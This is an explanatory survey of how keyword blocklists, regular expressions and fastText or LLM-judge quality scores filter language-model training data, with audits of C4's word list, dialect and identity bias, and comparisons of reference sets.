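# How keyword filters, regex rules and heuristic quality scores in training data shape language model behavior

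## What heuristic classifiers do in a training pipeline

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from examples, and its abilities depend heavily on which examples its developers chose. Developers can't read them all, so they sort most of them with heuristic classifiers. These are automatic rules or small models that need little computation and label a text by surface signs such as its words, its length or its similarity to a sample of good writing. A classifier is a filter if its label decides whether an example stays in the training data.

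Heuristic classifiers can misjudge a page because they rely on surface features. A word filter can flag a page about breast cancer screening because it contains a word on a list of obscenities, and miss a hateful page that contains none of the listed words. The important questions are which texts are misclassified and whether these errors change the finished model's behavior.

### The stages of training

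Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. Developers run the model over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web, and adjust it to predict each token from the ones before. The Allen Institute for AI released its open model family, Olmo 3, along with the data and the recipe. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by midtraining on 100 billion. Midtraining is the same prediction task on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix, with a lot of code, math and question answering.

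A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. Preference training then uses either pairs of answers with one marked as better, or scores from a reward signal, such as a program that checks a math result. Developers often call everything after midtraining "post-training".

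Training stages overlap. Olmo 3's midtraining mix already contains instruction data, and the K2 Team put transcripts of AI agents at work into midtraining rather than a later stage (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). So a rule designed for web pages can end up being applied to conversations.

### Removing, ranking and routing

The simplest use of heuristic classifiers is to remove documents. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They dropped pages that came from blocklisted spam and adult sites, were too short or too long, were full of symbols or repeated text, contained common spam phrases, or were not in English. These simple rules removed 84.6% of the collection, leaving 38.8 billion documents, before anyone assessed the quality of the pages. Developers also run phrase filters over fine-tuning conversations, as they did for Olmo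 3.

Ranking needs a quality score, a number meant to order examples by their value for training. Developers usually discard examples that score below a cut-off, but they can also use the score to decide how often the model sees the remaining pages. One scheme illustrated by Ettinger and colleagues discards the bottom 40% of pages and includes each page in the top 5% seven times.

Routing sends an example to a particular dataset, label or kind of response. For Olmo 3, one classifier sorted web pages into 24 topics and another into 20 quality tiers, which gave 480 bins, and the developers then chose how much to draw from each topic. In later stages, a prompt that a classifier labels as dangerous may go into the safety data, which teaches a model how to handle harmful requests, and may be paired with a refusal. Misrouting a harmless prompt this way is arguably worse than deleting it, because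 the model may then be trained on an example of refusing a harmless request.

### From word lists to language models

The crudest classifier is a word list. A blocklist marks a text for removal or closer checking if it contains a listed word or phrase. Developers have long used blocklists to keep harmful text out of pretraining data. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) catalogued this and other strategies from 55 technical reports. Word lists can also filter text by how advanced its ordinary vocabulary is. To limit its training set to elementary-school material, *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) used a list of the ages at which people learn each word and discarded any page where more than 5% of the words are learned after age 12.

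A regular expression describes a pattern of characters instead of a fixed word, so a single line of code can match every quadratic expression. Li and colleagues used a set of regular expressions to look for algebra or integral signs, and removed any page with at least one match.

Other rules count things. A repetition rule splits a page into lines, paragraphs or short runs of words and measures how much of it is duplicate. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists cut-offs used to filter the training data for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. A code file needed at least two stars on GitHub, and its most common word could make up no more than 30% of the text. A forum answer needed five votes. Stars and votes measure popularity, which is at best a rough stand-in for quality.

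*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) measured how much of a Common Crawl sample remained after filtering with such rules. It used the rules from two published web datasets, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline.

| Filter | What a page must pass | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English | a cut-off on a language score | 28.2% |
| Repetition | a limit on duplicate lines, paragraphs and phrases | 45.3% |
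| Stop words | at least two occurrences of words like "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | the three rules above and others like them | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | the RefinedWeb rules, removal of duplicates and a quality cut-off | 2.1% |

Only 28% of the archive's text passes as English, so the stop-word rule, which appears to test for real sentences, must also remove a lot of sound writing in other languages.

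The quality cut-off in the last row comes from fastText, a library for fast text classification. A fastText model turns each word, and often each short run of words, into a list of numbers, averages those lists, and converts the average into a probability with a single linear step. This discards most of the word order. To make a quality classifier, developers collect a small set of texts they trust and a sample of ordinary web pages, then train the model to tell the two apart. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) defines a new page's score as the probability that the page belongs to the trusted set. Developers keep the top-scoring fraction. For Olmo 3, the trusted set consisted of instruction data, chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, so its quality score measures how closely a page resembles those texts.

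An LLM judge is a language model that labels a text according to written instructions. Unlike a word list, it can take context into account. Developers seldom run a large judge over a whole dataset. According to *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026), the standard method since 2024 has been to have a large model score a sample of pages for educational value and then train a small classifier to imitate the scores. The small classifier reproduces the judge's mistakes and also makes new ones.

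### Why most of the rules are cheap

Li and colleagues drew their pages from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text already selected for educational value, and estimated that labeling all of it with Google's Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million. So they used the judge on a subset, trained a fastText model on its labels, and ran a classifier 50 times as expensive only on the roughly 266 million pages where fastText and the word-age rule agreed.

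*MoganBert-TR* (2026) reports the speeds of two classifiers on a Turkish web corpus. One, built on BERT, a small language model by current standards, processed about 96.5 documents a second. The other, a fastText model trained on the BERT classifier's decisions, processed about 8,880. At those rates, a single copy of the fastText model would process Olmo 3's 252.6 billion raw documents in about eleven months, while a single copy of the BERT classifier would take about 83 years. The two agreed on 94.4% of documents in a batch neither had trained on. That is good agreement, but at the same rate they would disagree on about 14 billion of Olmo 3's raw documents.

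Even a small LLM judge takes a lot of compute at this scale. The largest model that Idahl and colleagues built for labeling documents has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and takes about 10.3 hours to label a million documents on an H100, a data-center chip. At that rate, labeling the raw Olmo 3 collection would take about 2.6 million chip-hours. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 1.4 million chip-hours in total, or about 56 days on 1,024 H100s.

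Running the simple rules first reduces the compute needed to label web documents with a language model. After Ettinger and colleagues had also removed duplicates, 9.7 billion documents remained, and labeling those at the same rate would take about 100,000 chip-hours. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a similar job at Essential AI, in which a 0.5-billion-parameter model labeled 23.6 billion documents in about 90,000 chip-hours. Language models can therefore be used to filter web data, but the compute they need puts them at the end of the process, where they cannot restore pages that a word list has already deleted.

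### Precision, recall and base rates

Precision and recall measure a filter's errors. Precision is the share of flagged examples that should be flagged, and recall is the share of examples that should be flagged that the filter catches. A harmless example that the filter flags is a false positive, and a harmful one that it misses is a false negative. Both kinds of error are routine. As an example of false negatives, *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that toxic text persists in datasets already filtered by web address and by bad words.

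A filter's precision depends partly on the base rate, which is how common the target is in the data. Suppose that 1% of 1,000,000 web pages are harmful, and that a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It removes 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful pages and 49,500 of the 990,000 harmless ones. Only 9,000 of the 58,500 deleted pages were harmful, a precision of about 15%.

In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and a share *f* of harmless pages wrongly flagged:

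precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The same filter would have a precision of 67% if 10% of the pages were harmful, but less than 2% if only 0.1% were. This matters because the things developers look for on the web are usually rare. According to *Essential-Web v1.0*, mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl, so if a classifier with the error rates above were used to collect math pages, more than 90% of the pages it selected would not be math.

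The filter in the example is still useful. It cuts the harmful share of the remaining pages from 1% to about 0.1% and loses one harmless page in twenty, which a developer with more web text than they can train on may readily accept. Moving the cut-off changes how much harmful text gets through and how much harmless text is lost. Li and colleagues chose a very strict cut-off. On a test set of graded school reading, their pipeline let through none of the material above fifth grade, but it kept only about 35% of the material that belonged.

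### How selection changes what a model learns

Precision and recall count errors without recording where they fall. For that one needs a formula from statistics. Let *p*(*x*) be how common a text *x* is in the raw collection, and *k*(*x*) the chance that *x* survives the filter. The distribution that the model trains on is then

*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) · *k*(*x*) / *Z*

where *Z* is the overall share of texts that survive and makes the probabilities add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, and Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, use it to relate a biased sample to the population behind it.

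If *k*(*x*) is the same for every text, it cancels against *Z*, and *q* equals *p*. The model then trains on less data drawn from the same mix, though a topic with only a handful of pages may disappear by chance. If *k*(*x*) varies with topic, dialect or style, the mix changes.

If 5% of the 990,000 harmless pages in the example above, or 49,500 pages, are in a regional dialect and the false positives fall at random, dialect still makes up 5% of the harmless pages after filtering. But if half of the filter's 49,500 false positives are dialect pages, perhaps because the filter treats an everyday dialect word as an insult, the dialect share falls to 2.6%. Precision and recall are the same in both cases, so a developer who looked only at those two numbers would not notice the difference. This is a realistic worry. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025)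 cites earlier work on quality classifiers that may remove good text in dialect and colloquial language. In *LittleLearner*, the suitable passages that the pipeline wrongly removed were longer and used harder words than the ones it kept.

Statisticians can often correct a biased sample by giving extra weight to the kinds of example that selection made scarce. The correction that Cortes and colleagues analyze requires every example to have had some chance of selection. A strict blocklist violates that condition because it removes every page with a listed word, and reweighting the remaining pages can't restore the ones removed.

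Bad text that a filter lets through also does more damage when it follows a pattern. The K2 Team left unverified math solutions in the pretraining data because it reasoned that a wrong answer is a few bad tokens among thousands of good ones, but it filtered out defects that spoil many tokens, such as endless loops. Mohri and colleagues mixed random strings into web text and found that small models performed worse, while larger ones nearly matched models trained without the strings. But they argue that a model should learn a consistent falsehood, such as that Copenhagen is the capital of France, if enough pages repeat it. They did not test this.

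### Three kinds of evidence

The evidence for claims about how filters affect model behavior varies in strength. A dataset audit examines what a rule did to a collection of text. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, telling it to preserve the information, and scored both versions with three educational-quality classifiers. Depending on the classifier, roughly 5 to 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. This is good evidence that the scores respond to style, but the study didn't train a model on the result, so it provides no evidence about how a model would behave.

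Developers can test how a filter affects behavior by training two models in the same way on data that differs only in the filter. Ideally they also train a random-removal baseline, with the same number of examples deleted at random, to separate the effect of what the filter removed from the effect of having less data. Li and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter model on their elementary-school pages and an otherwise identical model on unfiltered FineWeb-Edu. Asked about Schrödinger's cat, the filtered model answered that it is "a cat with two faces", while the unfiltered model explained it as a thought experiment in quantum mechanics. On eighth-grade math problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each, the filtered model solved fewer than half as many as the unfiltered one. Filtering can clearly change behavior, but this filter was built to remove whole subjects, and a few percent of accidental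 errors may have much less effect.

The other claims are inferred from audits of data on which nobody trained a model, or from small models to large ones, and either inference can be wrong. When Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on pages chosen for their resemblance to a trusted collection, the strictest filtering often made the models worse at predicting that collection, contrary to what the resemblance would suggest, even as their accuracy on school science questions generally rose. Results can also reverse with model size. Mohri and colleagues found that their smallest model, at 15 million parameters, did better when trained on most of the filtered datasets than on raw web text, at every training length they tried. Models of 330 million parameters and up eventually did better on the raw text than on any of the five filtered datasets.

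## Removing web pages that contain listed words

The best-documented word list in language model training is the one used to filter C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. Researchers at Google built C4 from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl and used it to train a model called T5. Most of their rules were meant to remove text that wasn't natural English, such as lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and placeholder text. Another rule, aimed at offensive content, deleted any page containing even one entry from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".

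According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), the list was originally written to keep bad words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. An overcautious list does little harm there, because a user who doesn't get a suggestion only has to type a few more letters. But C4's filter removed the whole page for a single match, so a long article on contraception would disappear if it used the word "sex" once.

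Dodge and colleagues released C4 in versions with and without the word-list filter. Comparing them shows that the filter removed 7.6% of the pages (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the text (from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion).

### Why the rule falls on long pages

The 30 million removed pages held 42 billion tokens, an average of about 1,400 each. The surviving pages averaged 427. A rule that acts on any single match produces a gap like this even if long pages are no more obscene than short ones. If each token has a small chance *p* of being a listed word, independently of the others, a page of *n* tokens contains at least one listed word with probability

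1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1 in 10,000, the rule removes about 4% of pages with 427 tokens, 13% of pages with 1,400 tokens, 63% of pages with 10,000 tokens, and almost all novels. In a collection where nine pages out of ten have 300 tokens and the tenth has 3,000, all using listed words at this rate, the removed pages would average about 1,630 tokens and the surviving pages about 510, which is close to the averages in C4.

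Real pages don't fit the formula exactly, because listed words cluster. A pornographic page may contain hundreds and a recipe none. Toxic pages may also be longer. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) scored C4 with Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, and found that high-scoring pages were 2.5 times as long as average. Both effects probably contribute to the gap, but we can't separate them using the published totals. Longpre and colleagues also found that the list removed 29% of the data in the Pile, a collection with many books and research papers, whose documents are on average 2.4 times as long as C4's.

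A rule could instead use the share of listed words on a page, as the elementary-school filter in *LittleLearner* did with its 5% limit on advanced words. This would keep most long documents with a stray match, but it would also keep a long page with one vile paragraph.

### What was on the removed pages

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 removed pages and used an algorithm to sort them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, religion, gaming, infant care, law and politics, so a rule meant to catch obscenity had clearly removed a lot of ordinary writing. The remaining 69% of pages were not all harmless, since some clusters corresponded to hate speech and a cluster's theme describes only its typical page.

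They also searched for 22 kinds of words for groups of people, and compared how often each appeared on removed pages and in the whole corpus. Words for sexual orientation were the most strongly associated with removal, much more so than words for race or ethnicity. The researchers read a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the pages in this small sample were therefore removed correctly, but the mistakes removed pages about a subject that few other pages cover.

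Removing these pages affected how T5 splits words. Before training, developers build a vocabulary of word pieces from their text, and the T5 team built its English vocabulary from the cleaned version of C4. The listed words were absent from that text, so they didn't get pieces of their own. T5 splits "sex" into "s" and "ex", for example. It can still process the word, but its English pretraining text contained no examples of how people use it.

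### Whose English the list removed

To find out whether the list treated dialects differently, Dodge and colleagues used a model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and US census data on race and ethnicity in the places the tweets came from. The model gives each page a probability of being in African American English, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or a fourth category for other varieties, and they assigned each page to its most probable category.

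The word list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English and 7.2% of the rest. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4. One likely cause is that the list includes a reclaimed slur. People judge the slur less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one, but the filter removes any page that contains it, regardless of the speaker.

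These rates depend on the dialect model, which is poor on web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) repeated the count and got a similar result, with 447,032 pages in African American English without the list and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%. They also asked three native speakers to read a sample of the pages. The speakers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the pages to which the model gave a probability of 50 to 60%, but in only 23% of the pages above 90%. Many of the misclassified pages were lists of search terms or names of rappers, which contained many words that Black Twitter users often write but none of the dialect's grammar.

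The 42% figure therefore describes pages that share vocabulary with African American tweets, and the removal rate for pages actually written in the dialect could be higher or lower. Deas and colleagues provide better evidence for the direction of the effect. They ran a separate classifier that detects 17 grammatical constructions, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home", and found that every one was less frequent after filtering with the word list. The missing "is" had been the most common construction before filtering but was far less prominent among them afterwards.

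Newer filters still have this problem. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality. Most were more likely to keep White-aligned English than African American English, especially in social media posts and song lyrics.

### Seven filters compared

Unlike most filters, C4's list can be studied by outsiders. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Marco Stranisci and Christian Hardmeier looked for harm filters in the 55 technical reports and found that disclosure has declined. Early models such as BERT had no such filters because their developers relied on sources like Wikipedia and books. After prominent criticism of web-scale training data in 2021, a second group of developers described their filters in detail and often released the code. More recent reports give little detail. Google describes the filters for its Gemma models in a short passage that mentions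 heuristics and classifiers, and Stranisci and Hardmeier list GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 among the models whose reports don't mention a filtering strategy.

They then ran seven published filters on Common Crawl text from August 2024, in five samples of about 103,000 pages. In each sample they identified roughly 128,000 mentions of real people and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. They classed origins as Western or post-colonial, counting minorities such as African Americans as post-colonial. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed.

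| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
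| Similarity to OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The first five filters target harmful text, and they generally removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men. The gap is wide for C4's list and two of the classifiers, but negligible for Perspective. The percentages understate how much C4's rule would remove, because Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the word lists to single sentences, whereas the C4 team deleted the whole page containing a match.

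Some of the gender gap comes from the filters working as intended. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which isn't among the five most common in the full sample. But the filters also matched terms with harmless uses. The five most frequent matches for C4's list include "dick", which is also short for Richard, so the list may have removed mentions of some men because of their names. The Hatebase matches include "married to" and "slave", which is hard to avoid when writing about history.

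The last two filters in the table score a page by how closely it resembles a trusted collection, either Wikipedia or OpenWebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. They removed far more text than the other filters, and more mentions of men than of women. But they kept a larger share of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged than of all sentences, so flagged text made up more of what remained. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences and at least 90% of the flagged ones. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones.

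The harm filters also differ in what they flag. Of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged, profanity-check flagged only 35.8%. The developer's choice of filter therefore determines which kind of harm is removed and, to some extent, which people are left out of the data.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked whether people would agree with the filters. They ran four filters on Common Crawl sentences that mention gender or regional origin: C4's word list, Hatebase, the fastText classifier from the open dataset Dolma, and HateBERT, a small language model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. They also ran three guardrails, which are language models that check a deployed chatbot's prompts and answers for harm.

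Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided for each whether they would remove the text, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged.

The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and those are likely to be the hard ones, so the study doesn't show that the filters have a precision of 11.5%. The students agreed with each other on 85% of verdicts, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.46). Their standard was also lenient. One of them would have kept an advertisement for an escort agency, which all three guardrails had flagged, because some sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. Most developers would be happy to remove that page. Other flags are hard to defend by any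 standard, such as the Dolma classifier's flag on a sentence about scraping a wart to examine it.

Stranisci and colleagues also calculated flagging rates by identity among the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the audit's four filters had flagged. C4's word list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people, 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people, 61.4% of those mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. These rates show how much of the flagging came from the word list, not how often the list flags sentences about each group.

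Suppose the filters together flag 100 of 1,000 sentences about one group and 200 of 1,000 about another, and the word list accounts for 77 of the first and 97 of the second. By the audit's measure, the list's rates are 77% and 48.5%, which makes it look much harsher on the first group. In fact it flagged 7.7% of that group's sentences and 9.7% of the other's. The real rates may well differ in the direction Stranisci and colleagues believe, given what Dodge and colleagues found about words for sexual orientation, but the audit's percentages can't establish that.

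The same problem affects the guardrails. Two of the three agreed fairly well with C4's word list (a kappa of about 0.5) but hardly at all with the other filters. If the word list accounts for a larger share of the flagged sentences about a group, these two guardrails will tend to flag more of those sentences too.

The highest rate is for Central America, where C4's list flagged 99.3% of the sentences. The guardrail Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of them, against 26.2% for other regions. The Central American sample contains at least about 445 sentences, so these rates don't come from just a handful. That minimum follows from the rounded percentages flagged by Hatebase (0.2%) and HateBERT (0.4%), since each must correspond to a whole number of sentences.

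Repetition is harder to rule out. Hundreds of sentences from one adult site, each naming the same nationality, would produce nearly uniform verdicts like these. The audit doesn't report how many distinct passages or pages the region's sentences came from. The researchers resampled whole documents to allow for repetition when estimating the agreement between systems, but their confidence intervals for the identity rates treat every sentence as independent. Until someone reads the sentences, the figure is weak evidence of bias against Central Americans.

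### Whether the losses reach the model

Dodge and colleagues say that removing text from and about minorities directly causes models to perform poorly on such text, but they didn't train a model to check. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on variants of C4 and the Pile, but to answer a different question. Some variants excluded documents above a cut-off on Perspective's toxicity score, and one excluded every document that matched C4's word list.

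They then tested toxic generation by having each model continue a set of prompts many times and scoring the continuations with Perspective. They tested toxicity identification by fine-tuning each model to recognize hateful or offensive text. The table shows the percentage change from a model trained on C4 without either kind of filter.

| Filter on C4 | Data kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification |
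|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, cut-off 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Perspective, cut-off 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| C4's word list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| Perspective, cut-off 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Perspective, cut-off 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Removal of the least toxic pages | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |

Filtering with the word list reduces toxic output. Longpre and colleagues estimated that a harmless prompt had a 41.8% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts without the filter, and a 31.8% chance with it. But the list is wasteful, since it removed 21% of the data for roughly the benefit that Perspective achieved by removing 14%. The comparison is a little biased toward Perspective, because Perspective also scored the continuations, and a model trained on text that Perspective rates well should do well on that test.

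Filtering also reduced the models' general ability somewhat. Average question-answering scores fell as the Perspective cut-off became stricter, by 0.7% at a cut-off of 0.9 and 2.7% at 0.3. Scores on biomedical questions fell by about 3% after the filter had removed only 5% of the data, as one would expect if it was discarding medical pages. But at the same cut-off, scores on common-sense questions rose by about as much. Longpre and colleagues could run each setting only once, so differences of this size may be noise.

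They also had no baseline with data removed at random, and they acknowledge that the lower scores might come from having less data. The last row of the table is some evidence against that explanation. The model trained without the least toxic 8% of C4 was better at identifying toxicity than the unfiltered model and scored 1.7% higher on question answering, despite having less data. This suggests that the effect of a filter depends on which data it removes as well as how much.

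None of these tests covered dialect. The closest evidence comes from *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021), which tested several methods for making GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic. The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. They compared harmless tweets in White-aligned English with equivalent tweets in African American English, and with tweets that mention minority identities.

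Perplexity rose on all the text, but disproportionately on the African American English tweets and the identity mentions. One method, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state during generation, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on White-aligned English and 4.3 on identity mentions. GPT-2's perplexity was initially about three times higher on African American English than on White-aligned English, and it was almost 400 times higher with another method at its strongest setting. Human raters also found that the models' text strayed off topic more often after prompts in African American English.

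Xu and colleagues blame the toxicity classifiers' training data. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mark it as toxic, and many toxic comments are aimed at minorities, so classifiers learn to treat both the dialect and the names of minority groups as signs of toxicity.

Most of these methods act while the model is generating text and don't change its training data, so the factor of 400 isn't evidence about word lists. Only one method, training GPT-2 further on comments that annotators had labeled nontoxic, resembles a data filter. It also widened the gap between dialects, though it damaged fluency the least. It is therefore plausible that filtering dialect text out of pretraining data would make a model worse at the dialect. We can't infer from this result how much worse a model gets when C4's word list removes some 40% of an already tiny category.

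That experiment is feasible because both versions of C4 are public. Deleting 30 million pages at random would remove only about 15 billion tokens, while the word list removes 42 billion because it tends to remove long pages. The random baseline would therefore have to delete pages of similar length to those the list removes.

### The case for filtering, and for keeping some toxic text

For a developer, a word list may still be a reasonable choice. It takes almost no compute to run, anyone can read it, and it cut toxic output by about a quarter. The 42 billion tokens it removed from C4 are less than 1% of the tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3. C4's filters also may not have been too strict overall. Longpre and colleagues cite Luccioni and Viviano, who found hate speech and sexually explicit pages in C4 even after filtering and recommended filtering more. But a loss that is trivial for English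 as a whole can be large for a dialect that accounts for 0.07% of the pages.

The tradeoff also depends on what happens after pretraining. Developers now have other ways to stop a model from producing toxic text, so Longpre and colleagues suggest relying on those and letting the model learn to recognize toxicity during pretraining. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models of about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 and added different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, so that it made up between 0 and 25% of the mix.

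The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the more toxic its output was and the better it recognized toxicity. The researchers then steered the models away from toxicity by shifting some of their internal activations during generation. After strong steering, the models with a moderate share of 4chan were less toxic than the model trained on C4 alone, but the benefit reversed at the highest shares. They propose that a model with few examples of toxicity represents it in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those concepts too, and that more examples make the representation more distinct and easier to suppress.

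These were small models, and 4chan threads are very different from the medical and legal pages that C4's list removed by mistake. But the result weakens the assumption that less toxic training data always means a less toxic product. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) similarly reports that filtering pretraining data can give lasting protection against unwanted scientific knowledge, but not against toxicity or attempts to comply with harmful requests.

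*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) proposes a compromise between deleting toxic text and training on it as usual. Its method, SLUNG, aims to let a model learn from toxic text as input without training it to produce such text. The researchers continued training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of them from toxic Reddit documents, and used a fastText classifier to score each sentence for toxicity. The classifier's mistakes would still matter, but they would do less harm than deleting a page. If it wrongly marked a sentence in African American English as toxic, the model could still learn to understand the sentence but wouldn't learn to write like that.

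## Scoring web pages for quality

A quality classifier keeps web pages that resemble writing the developers already trust, whereas a word list removes pages that contain certain words. According to Nait Saada and colleagues, the developers of GPT-3, Llama and PaLM all used such classifiers, as did the builders of several widely used public datasets.

### From a reference set to a score

Developers train the classifier to distinguish pages in a trusted collection (the reference set) from a random sample of web pages, and keep the pages that score highest. Nobody labels any page as bad, and the random sample includes many good pages. The classifier learns to give lower scores to pages with features that are more common in the random sample than in the reference set.

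*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes an early version. OpenAI's reference set combined Wikipedia, a collection of books and WebText, its own collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. The classifier was a logistic regression on word counts. Instead of a fixed cut-off, OpenAI drew a random number for each page from a Pareto distribution, which mostly produces small values, and kept the page if the number exceeded one minus its score. A page with score *s* therefore survived with probability

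1 / (2 − *s*)⁹

A page with a score of 1 was always kept. The chance of being kept was 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5 and 0.2% at zero. OpenAI wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also some that were unlike the reference set. This rule does not remove any kind of page entirely, whereas a fixed cut-off can.

The exponent of 9 controls how strict the filter is. *The Pile* (2021) applied the same rule with its own classifier, but used an exponent of 3 to get the amount of text it needed. That kept 24% of its Common Crawl pages, while an exponent of 9 would have kept 6%.

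### The reference set defines quality

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) provide the most thorough comparison of reference sets, in *DataComp-LM*. They fixed the model and training recipe and varied only the data, so differences in the results reflect the choice of pages. Their classifiers were fastText models trained on about 400,000 documents, half from the reference set and half from web text that had already passed the RefinedWeb rules.

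The table shows results for models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. CORE is an average over 22 tests, scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, where guessing scores about 25. OpenHermes 2.5 is a set of instructions with answers, and ELI5 is the Reddit forum for simple explanations.

| Reference set | Pages kept | CORE | MMLU |
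|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books, similar to GPT-3's | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |

A model of the same size trained on the published RefinedWeb dataset, which was built without a quality classifier, scored 36.9 on CORE. That dataset came from a slightly different pipeline, so the comparison is rough, but selecting pages that resemble Wikipedia or OpenWebText2 may not have helped at all. On these tests, Wikipedia was a worse guide for choosing training data than a Reddit forum, though most people would call it better writing. Li, Fang and colleagues also found that human judgments of quality were of limited use for picking training data.

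The winning reference set consists of questions and answers, as do many of the tests, so some of the gain may come from this match in format and subject. The gain probably doesn't come from leaked test questions, because removing passages that overlapped with MMLU didn't lower the MMLU score, which went from 51.8 to 52.7 in a longer training run.

It is also surprising how little compute the best method needs. In tests on models with 1.4 billion parameters, filtering with fastText gave a CORE score of 30.2, compared with 28.6 for asking a language model whether each page was useful and 27.5 for the RefinedWeb rules alone. Ranking pages by how many others link to them gave 26.1, which was worse than not ranking them.

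Li, Fang and colleagues used the fastText classifier to keep the top 10% of pages, and called the result DCLM-Baseline. The Allen Institute then used DCLM-Baseline as the web portion of OLMo 2's pretraining data. OLMo 2 was therefore trained on web pages selected by a word-based classifier, which had itself been trained on chatbot instructions and Reddit answers. The institute chose similar reference material again for Olmo 3.

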